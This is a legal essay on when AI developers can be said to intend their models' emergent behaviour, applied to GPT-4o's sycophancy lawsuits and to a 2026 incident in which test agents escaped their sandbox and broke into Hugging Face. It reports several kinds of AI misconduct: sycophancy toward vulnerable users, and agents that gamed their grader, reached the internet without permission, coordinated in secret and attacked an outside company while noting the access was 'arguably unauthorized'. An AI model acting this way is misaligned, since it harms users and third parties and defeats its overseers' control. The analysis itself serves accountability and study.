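The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the ruling as the Supreme Court's first to accept willful blindness in place of actual knowledge, which could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge. The Singapore judges accept a similar idea, which they call "Nelsonian knowledge" after Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye.

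An AI developer that never thought of testing long conversations may be negligent, but it is not willfully blind. One that suspects a problem and keeps putting off the test is probably reckless. One that withholds long conversations from its outside evaluators because it expects the conversations to look bad is behaving much like Pentalpha, and a court could treat it as knowing what the evaluators would have found. That still would not show that the developer wanted the behavior, because willful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for purpose.

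### Conditions for adopting a behavior

No court has set out a test for when a developer adopts an emergent behavior, but these cases suggest five conditions:

- **Knowledge of the pattern.** The company knows what kind of thing the model does and roughly how often, or has deliberately avoided finding out.
- **Power to change it.** The company still controls the model and has some workable way to remove or reduce the behavior, which may include withdrawing the model.
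- **Time to act.** The company has had long enough to check the finding and respond to it.
- **A decision to continue.** Someone with authority releases the model or keeps it running in light of what the company knows. Months of inaction can show such a decision as clearly as the minutes of a meeting.
- **Benefit from the behavior.** The company gains from the behavior itself, and this gain is part of its reason for keeping it.

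If a company meets every condition except benefit, it has chosen to tolerate the behavior. Whether tolerating it is wrong depends on how serious the risk is and how good the company's reasons are. Benefit turns toleration into direct intent, because the behavior then serves the company's purpose. A court that treats foreseeing a virtually certain result as intent could drop the benefit condition, but the company's motive would probably still affect how harshly the court judged it.

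A gain does not count toward adoption if it played no part in the decision to leave the behavior in place. The price Boonen set produced a huge profit, but the judges accepted that he had not set it to exploit anyone's mistake.

### Four versions of the chatbot company

Suppose the chatbot has a million long conversations a month. At a rate of 2%, it affirms false beliefs in about 20,000 of them. If one affirmed belief in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, as in the earlier example, the company should expect about two injuries a month. After it receives the memo in March, it could respond in several ways:

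| What the company does | Knowledge | Power | Time | Decision | Benefit as a reason | What this supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigates the finding | Partial | Unclear | Not yet | Not yet | No | Neither intent nor recklessness, at first |
| Keeps the behavior because the fix would cause worse harm | Yes | Only at greater risk to users | Yes | Yes | No | Neither direct intent nor recklessness |
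| Ships a partial fix | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes, for what remains | No | At most negligence or recklessness |
| Keeps the behavior because usage rises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intent |

**The company is still investigating.** The tester's 2% might come from unusual test questions, so the company spends two weeks reading real conversations. It does not yet know the true rate or whether it can reduce that rate, and a careful company would carry out a short, serious investigation. But if the company has strong evidence of injuries, leaving the model running without even a warning could be reckless from the first day. And if the investigation is still going in September because nobody wants to write down the result, that would begin to look like willful blindness.

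**The fix would cause worse harm.** The company trains a version that stops affirming false beliefs, but this version more often tells people with urgent symptoms that they can wait. The company estimates that the new version would prevent the two injuries a month but cause ten others. If it keeps the old version, it knows about the flattery but does not aim at it, like the company that kept flattery for the sake of its medical answers. The risk is also not reckless if the estimate is honest and there is no safer choice.

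The company often has a safer choice, such as limiting the length of conversations, since the behavior appears in long ones, or withdrawing the chatbot from the users most at risk. If a limit would prevent most of the harm with little downside, the failed fix does not excuse the company. Refusing to impose the limit could then be negligent or reckless, depending on how well the company understood the danger.

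**The company ships a partial fix.** An update reduces the rate from 2% to 0.5%, which leaves about 5,000 affirmed beliefs a month. The company knows these will continue, but it has probably not been negligent if it has done what it reasonably can. If another week of work would reduce the rate to 0.1%, preventing another 4,000 cases a month, and the company decides not to bother, that would support negligence, or recklessness if it consciously accepted a substantial risk for so little reason. If it stopped at 0.5% because users would return less often below that level, it would be keeping the remaining flattery on purpose.

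The update also shows that the company had some power to change the behavior. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later repair to prove that a defendant was at fault, because that would discourage repairs. But they may be able to use it to show that a fix was possible, if the defendant denies this.

**The company keeps the behavior because it increases usage.** As in the earlier example, users return 5% less often to a version without the flattery, though nothing is wrong with that version's answers. The head of the product reads the results and decides to keep the flattering version because users return to it more often. The company now meets all five conditions, which supports a finding of direct intent even though the flattery began as an accident.

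The finding requires evidence of why the company kept the model running. If usage had risen while the company was struggling to find a fix, the increase alone would not show the reason. The finding would also cover only the affirming of false beliefs. The company does not profit from the two injuries a month and may sincerely wish to prevent them, so on these facts it is more likely to be reckless about the injuries than to intend them. Its decision also would not make the February conversations intentional, because nobody at the company had connected the facts at that time.

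## ChatGPT's excessive agreement with users, 2024 to 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it agree with users far too readily. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. Families who have sued the company say GPT-4o was dangerous to vulnerable users for much longer.

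### How the update went wrong

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers.

OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

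Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI said it had not intended this and acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health.

OpenAI's tests gave little warning. Results on its fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well.

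Some of the experienced staff who tried the model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the staff's impressions against favorable numbers and released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

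### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the release. Some were also researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore knew of a general risk, but that is far from being virtually certain that this update would flatter people. It expected the changes to be subtle and did not announce them prominently. On this account, the release looks more negligent than reckless, although internal messages could show that someone understood the danger better than OpenAI's published statements suggest.

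OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company expected. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. The company could have kept the behavior, but on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

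**After withdrawal.** OpenAI now knew that its tests could miss sycophancy and that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to test future models for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available after withdrawing the faulty update. It replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025 but soon brought it back for paying users after many complained. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than nine months after withdrawing the update.

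This does not mean that OpenAI kept the faulty version for nine months. The company described the restored version as more balanced. To show that OpenAI left a harmful behavior in place, a plaintiff would have to prove that the restored version was also harmfully sycophantic and that the company knew it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, gives some support for the first point. It describes reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions before the update, which then made the problem much worse. But these reports are anecdotes and do not show how common the problem was or what OpenAI knew.

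### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before the update. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mainly for schoolwork, and later confided in it about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC for the family that October, alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family about them and gave him information about methods.

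The April update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, and what OpenAI learned from it is not evidence of what the company knew while he was alive. OpenAI was describing that update when it admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but his family's lawyers quote the admission as if it described the model Adam used. The family needs earlier evidence of what the company knew, and much of what they offer concerns OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT's behavior, which OpenAI has called the Model Spec since May 2024.

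| Date | What the rules told ChatGPT to do |
| --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not change or quit the conversation, but also not encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm, while still not quitting the conversation and not encouraging or enabling self-harm |

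The February 2025 version also omitted self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The family alleges that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking.

Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that, according to the family's lawyers, the October amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, called relaxing the safeguards an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". If the family can prove this, it may receive more in damages.

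A written rule is a policy that people chose, not an emergent behavior. If ChatGPT kept talking to Adam about suicide because OpenAI had trained it to stay in such conversations, then OpenAI specified that behavior rather than accepting it after it emerged by accident. But OpenAI's rules prohibited ChatGPT from enabling self-harm, so the family would need more than proof that the company deliberately changed its rules to show that it intended ChatGPT to give Adam information about methods.

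Edelson answers that the rules contradicted each other because they told ChatGPT to continue the conversation but not to enable self-harm. In principle, the rules are compatible, since a crisis counselor can stay on the phone with someone without helping them hurt themselves. The more plausible criticism is that OpenAI should have known its model could not reliably do both, which is a claim about foresight and care.

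The change may also have been smaller than the family suggests. Its lawyers read the 2022 rules as requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. But the passage they quote covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, so it may not have applied to a user who only said he felt suicidal. OpenAI could have had a good reason for telling ChatGPT not to abandon someone in distress. As in the *Feeney* case, a believable alternative reason makes it harder to infer that the company acted because of the harm.

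Despite the phrase "intentional misconduct", the family's legal claims include defective design, negligence and wrongful death, but no intentional tort. In seeking punitive damages, the lawyers allege "conscious disregard" for users' safety, and Ostrovsky reports that they will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. In effect, they claim that OpenAI intentionally changed its rules and thereby recklessly endangered users, not that it intended Adam's death.

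### Flagged messages and long conversations

The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If so, OpenAI had information about a particular person in danger, but the lawyers do not identify any employee who read the flags.

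Under systems intentionality, a court could ask what OpenAI had designed its system to do with such flags. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text but never ended its conversations with Adam. This suggests that OpenAI could have intervened, and it may also reflect the company's priorities, but it does not show that anyone at the company knew about Adam.

On August 26, 2025, the day the family sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. No developer would design safeguards to weaken in this way. OpenAI said it had learned about the problem "over time" but did not say when. The lawyers accept that it may have found out while testing GPT-4o or in the months after release.

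Their account of those tests makes it harder to prove that OpenAI knew early on that its safeguards would fail. They infer from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 that the company originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns. If OpenAI had only the perfect results before release, they gave it no reason to expect the safeguards to fail. The tests may have been careless, but willful blindness would require that OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out about the problem.

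The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024. They make this allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim direct knowledge. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. The company's internal records could show which account is more accurate.

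OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that he had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

### The other lawsuits in California

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge approved a request to handle 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT together, including the Raines'. The coordinated cases are known as JCCP 5431. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order did not address whether OpenAI was liable.

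The plaintiffs who first asked for coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent on it, partly through "heightened sycophancy". *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that plaintiffs in four cases accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that those in one of the four also allege manslaughter. These accusations support claims of negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. The plaintiffs are therefore alleging a deliberate crime to help prove a civil claim that does not require deliberate conduct.

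A federal court ruled on a related case in April 2026. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Emily Lyons, the administrator of his estate, alleges that months of conversations with ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid belief that his family was spying on him. His mother's estate had already sued in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the two cases were so similar.

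Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg refused, reasoning that a claim for failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the risk in question. The risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may differ from the risk that he would hurt his mother. The ruling was procedural, so it did not decide what OpenAI knew. But it suggests that general evidence about sycophancy may not be enough, and that plaintiffs may have to show that OpenAI knew of the risk of the kind of harm that occurred.

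The timing is better for Lyons than for the Raines. Soelberg and his mother died more than three months after OpenAI publicly acknowledged that an overly agreeable model could raise mental health concerns, so Lyons can use that acknowledgment as evidence of what the company knew.

OpenAI has also relied on the difference between general and specific knowledge in a Florida lawsuit, in which a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the man suspected of the mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

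The number of coordinated cases in California had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The state attorneys general

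The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had brought a similar case in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers and use many of the same passages.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe, especially for children, when they were not. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. Because the main claim is about what OpenAI told the public, the states could win it without proving that the company wanted ChatGPT to do any of these things.

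The states go further on sycophancy, citing it and some models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. If the states could prove this, it would show direct intent, because OpenAI would have been using flattery to keep customers.

OpenAI's account of the April update gives this allegation only limited support. The company released the update because trial users liked it, but later withdrew it despite their approval. Altman also denied such a motive in an October 2025 post, reproduced in the Raines' complaint. He wrote that a new version of ChatGPT could act like a friend if users wanted it to, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". A chief executive's denial is weak evidence, and internal records of how OpenAI chose its reward signals would be much more informative.

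OpenAI told the states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with them on industry-wide policies. The reply addresses the allegations about children but not the one about manipulating users in general.

Private plaintiffs filed more suits in San Francisco on the same day. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists manslaughter and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide among the claims in three of them.

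### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company had said in August that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and 0.07% of 700 million would be about 490,000 people a week.

The estimate describes the condition of ChatGPT's users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Some people would have psychosis or mania even if they had never used a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. To measure harm, OpenAI would need a comparison, such as randomly giving some users a flattering model and others a less flattering one. If 70 per 100,000 users in both groups showed signs of psychosis or mania, the flattery would have made no measurable difference. If the rate were 90 with the flattering model and 70 with the other, flattery would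 account for about 20 cases per 100,000 users, or 140,000 among 700 million.

Even as a count of people in distress, the estimate could be far off, because even a low error rate can distort the count of a rare condition. If the method wrongly counted one unaffected user in 2,000, about 350,000 of the 490,000 people counted would be unaffected. The method could also miss people who are unwell but never show it in a conversation.

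In a September 2025 interview, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. The Raines' lawyers cite this figure as evidence of an epidemic, but it has a similar problem, because it does not show how many of those people would have lived if they had not used ChatGPT.

These estimates are more useful as evidence that OpenAI knew, by October 2025 at the latest, that a very large number of vulnerable people might be using ChatGPT every week. If a behavior seriously harmed only one in 1,000 of the estimated 490,000, it would still harm 490 people a week.

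### Which premises the public record supports

The best-supported premise is that a company acts when it leaves a behavior in place. OpenAI controls the models in ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it changed one overnight and replaced it within about a day. A company that can do this is choosing to keep a model running. OpenAI made an even clearer choice when it brought GPT-4o back in August 2025.

The people who decided to release the April update weighed the favorable test results against the testers' doubts, so there is little need to assume that a company can know what no single employee knows. That assumption could matter more in the Raine case if no employee ever read the flags on Adam's messages.

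The evidence for the remaining premise, that knowing can amount to intending, depends on the date. Before April 2025, the public record shows that OpenAI was aware of a risk, but not that it was virtually certain of any particular harm. By late August 2025, OpenAI knew that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Because it had hundreds of millions of users, it could be nearly sure that the safeguards would sometimes fail, though not that a failure would injure someone. This supports a finding that OpenAI knew about the behavior, but that knowledge would count as intent only under a broad definition.

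Under a narrower definition of intent, a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI kept GPT-4o because its flattery brought people back. Some users were attached to the model, and their complaints led OpenAI to restore it, but they may have liked its writing or tone rather than its flattery. The most useful evidence would be a test of flattery like the one the hypothetical chatbot company ran, and a record of how OpenAI used the result. The Raines would need such evidence from before April 11, 2025.

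## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Unlike flattery, which may bring users back to a chatbot, the break-in gave OpenAI nothing it wanted. Anyone arguing that the company intended it therefore has to rely mainly on what the company knew.

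### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a known security flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret code. OpenAI ran the tasks in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep agents off the open internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

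OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that the agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That duration fits OpenAI's dates better than the under two days given in some early accounts.

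OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

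The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had obtained each code. Their most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the codes were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

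The outside assessment is much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked at OpenAI for six days and concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they did not examine how the company had handled earlier warnings.

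### What OpenAI knew, and who knew it

OpenAI's own account shows that different groups of employees saw different parts of the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents in training used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
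| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity caused an outage | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and they closed the known routes |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Leaders of the incident response had not grasped the existence of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
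| July 19 to 20 | A new alert led to an investigation | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

By July 7, some employees knew that agents had reached the internet, some knew about the message board, and some knew about the compromised service. The collective knowledge doctrine would let a court combine these facts. Even combined, they do not amount to knowledge that agents would break into another company, because OpenAI's account does not describe anyone seeing agents enter outside systems before July.

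On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file used a login token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. On May 26, agents used other exposed tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI lists these events in its report but does not say that anyone noticed them at the time. If internal messages showed that in late May the team saw agents using strangers' credentials, the case against the company would be much stronger.

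It is also unclear what the engineers understood in early July. OpenAI's researchers described the message board at a security conference in August, and Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents restored it after engineers shut it down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the engineers cleared the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. If they shut it down on purpose, they must have known that it existed before the tests resumed, but if they erased it by accident, they may not have known.

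OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). That belief is good evidence that the company did not expect another escape. It had closed the routes the agents had used but done nothing about their tendency to look for new ones. They found another way onto the internet within about a day of the restart.

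### What the benchmark's paper had recorded

The paper that introduced ExploitGym in May 2026 had already described agents departing from their instructions. Wang, Schiller and colleagues, who include two OpenAI employees, report in *ExploitGym* that GPT-5.5 obtained 210 secret codes. In 90 of those cases (43%), it used a different flaw from the one it was assigned. Some agents decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the software for a new one.

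These agents went beyond the assigned flaw, but they were still attacking software that the test had provided. The paper therefore gave OpenAI good reason to expect cheating inside the test, but much less reason to expect an attack on a third party. The late May sightings gave more reason to expect such an attack, because they showed agents leaving the test environment.

Wang and colleagues also warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI calculated that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A developer can expect persistent agents to look for a way around the rules if it gives them impossible tasks and a lot of time, though OpenAI calculated these figures only after the attack.

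One of the outside investigators later wrote a blog post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An expert's surprise is some evidence that the attack was hard to foresee, but this expert was an outsider who had not seen the alerts OpenAI's staff received in May and June.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, examined how it might apply to the incident. Its relevant provisions require different states of mind:

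| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| § 1030(a)(2) | Obtaining information through unauthorized access | Intentional access |
| § 1030(a)(4) | Using unauthorized access to commit fraud | Intent to defraud |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Causing damage through unauthorized access | Intentional access, with recklessness about the damage |

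Cohen and colleagues think OpenAI could plausibly be liable under the last provision. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk when it gave a powerful model hacking tasks, switched off safeguards and left an indirect connection to the outside world. They add that victims might sue under another part of the law, which lets anyone harmed by a violation seek compensation.

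This argument covers only the damage part of the offense, for which recklessness is enough. The access still has to be intentional. A company that carelessly lets its agents escape may be reckless about everything that follows without having intended to enter anyone's computer. A victim who sues has the same difficulty, because the right to compensation depends on a violation.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows why the difference between intending access and intending damage matters. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security without disrupting anything, but the program spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit, a federal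 appeals court in New York, disagreed, holding that "intentionally" in the version of the law then in force applied to gaining access and not to causing damage.

Cohen and colleagues cite the case in support of liability, and it helps a prosecutor in two ways. The court treated the program's entry into other computers as Morris's own act, even though he was no longer directing it, and held him responsible for damage he had not wanted. But Morris had designed his program to get into computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to keep the agents contained.

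The court's account of the law's history helps a prosecutor even less. In 1986, Congress changed the required state of mind for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to punish deliberate intrusions, not mistaken or careless ones. A court that relied on this history might refuse to treat foreseen access as intended access, and so reject the second premise of the argument that a company intends what it knows about and keeps.

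Cohen and colleagues also mention *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. The same distinction applies, because Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars and the dispute was about the update's effects.

### Whether anyone at OpenAI intended the access

One could argue that OpenAI intended the attack, since it asked the agents to break into computers as part of the test and trained the main model to persist. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their tasks, and that this behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. If a developer's design choices count as intent, the attack was behavior that OpenAI's reward signal had encouraged, directed at the wrong target.

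The prosecutor's best evidence would be the decision to resume testing on July 7. OpenAI restarted the same kind of test just after finding that someone had taken control of one of its internal services. Its staff had known for over a week that agents were using an unapproved message board. If the people who approved the restart knew all this, a court could find that they consciously disregarded a serious risk.

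After the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and controls it uses in its public products. It also said that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own estimates, but they suggest it could have run a much safer test.

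The defense can accept nearly all of this and still deny intent. OpenAI did ask the agents to break into a computer, but it meant them to break into software it had supplied for the purpose, not into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the agents were instructed to use only the assigned flaw. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, which a court would want to read.

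The agents' reasoning does not show that OpenAI intended the break-in. During the attack, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and noted the risk, but still gave its goal as a reason to continue. Nobody at OpenAI was reading the agents' reasoning at the time. Respondeat superior, the doctrine under which employers are liable for what employees do in their jobs, does not cover AI agents.

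OpenAI also did not keep the behavior once it knew about the break-in. It stopped the ExploitGym tests within about a day of the July 19 alert, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. The earlier escapes are harder to excuse, because the company resumed testing after some of its staff knew of them. But the restart still does not meet the benefit condition for adopting a behavior, because an agent that cheats spoils the measurement OpenAI was trying to make. The public record therefore supports negligence, and perhaps recklessness, much better than it supports intentional access.

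### Anthropic's three incidents

Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. A model told this might treat any system it could reach as part of the test, so these break-ins may be weaker evidence of the models' tendencies than the attack on Hugging Face is.

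Anthropic found the incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review transcripts of its old tests. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic had stored the transcripts without reading them, so it is hard to say that it intended access it did not know about. It could still have been negligent in setting up the tests and in not reading the transcripts.

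Anthropic learned of its incidents because it looked for them. After July 2026, a developer that runs similar tests would be close to willful blindness if it avoided reading its old transcripts because it suspected they contained such incidents.

### The lawsuits over agent testing

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), relies on a California computer crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

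"Knowingly" should be easier to prove than "intentionally", the standard in the federal law, because the nonprofit does not have to show that OpenAI intended the access. The nonprofit also cites a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. It still has to show that OpenAI knew of the access, and the company says it learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

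California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on November 16. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state calls the attack foreseeable and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Neither accusation requires proof that OpenAI wanted its agents to break into anything. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Only the episodes that OpenAI knew about before July can show that it should have expected the attack.

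OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a poor answer on foreseeability, because a developer should plan for a problem that the whole industry has identified, though it may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant.

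Iowa, one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT, also brought a separate count over the company's testing of agents.

### A first break-in and a repetition

As far as the public record shows, the July attack was the first time OpenAI's agents had attacked another company on this scale. They had left their test environment before, and some employees knew that. The attack therefore repeated earlier behavior only in a general sense, and knowing that agents sometimes reach the internet is much less specific than knowing that they will attack somebody there.

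Since OpenAI's disclosure, developers cannot easily claim that such an attack is unforeseeable. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the nonprofit has asked for an order to stop the agents from hacking again. If OpenAI repeated the test with the same model and the same weak controls, and its agents broke into another company, a court could easily find that OpenAI was reckless.

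Finding intent would still take more. Suppose a developer learns that one agent in 1,000, on average, attacks an outside system under certain test conditions, and then runs 10,000 agents under the same conditions. If the agents act independently, the developer can be virtually certain that at least one will attack, because the chance that none attacks is about 1 in 22,000.

But the agents in July did not act independently. Hundreds joined in after a few shared a way in, so attacks are likely to come in clusters. Suppose instead that nine test runs in ten produce no attacks and the tenth produces 100. The average is still one agent in 1,000, but each run has a 90% chance of producing no attacks. The developer would be taking a serious risk with other people's systems, but it would not be virtually certain of harming them.

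A developer could directly intend a repetition if it had come to want the break-ins. A company might decide that attacks on real systems measure its agents' abilities better than any sandbox can, and leave a route to them open for that reason. The access would then be part of its plan, and it would intend to enter other people's computers, as Morris did.

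## What a finding of intent would change for liability and regulation

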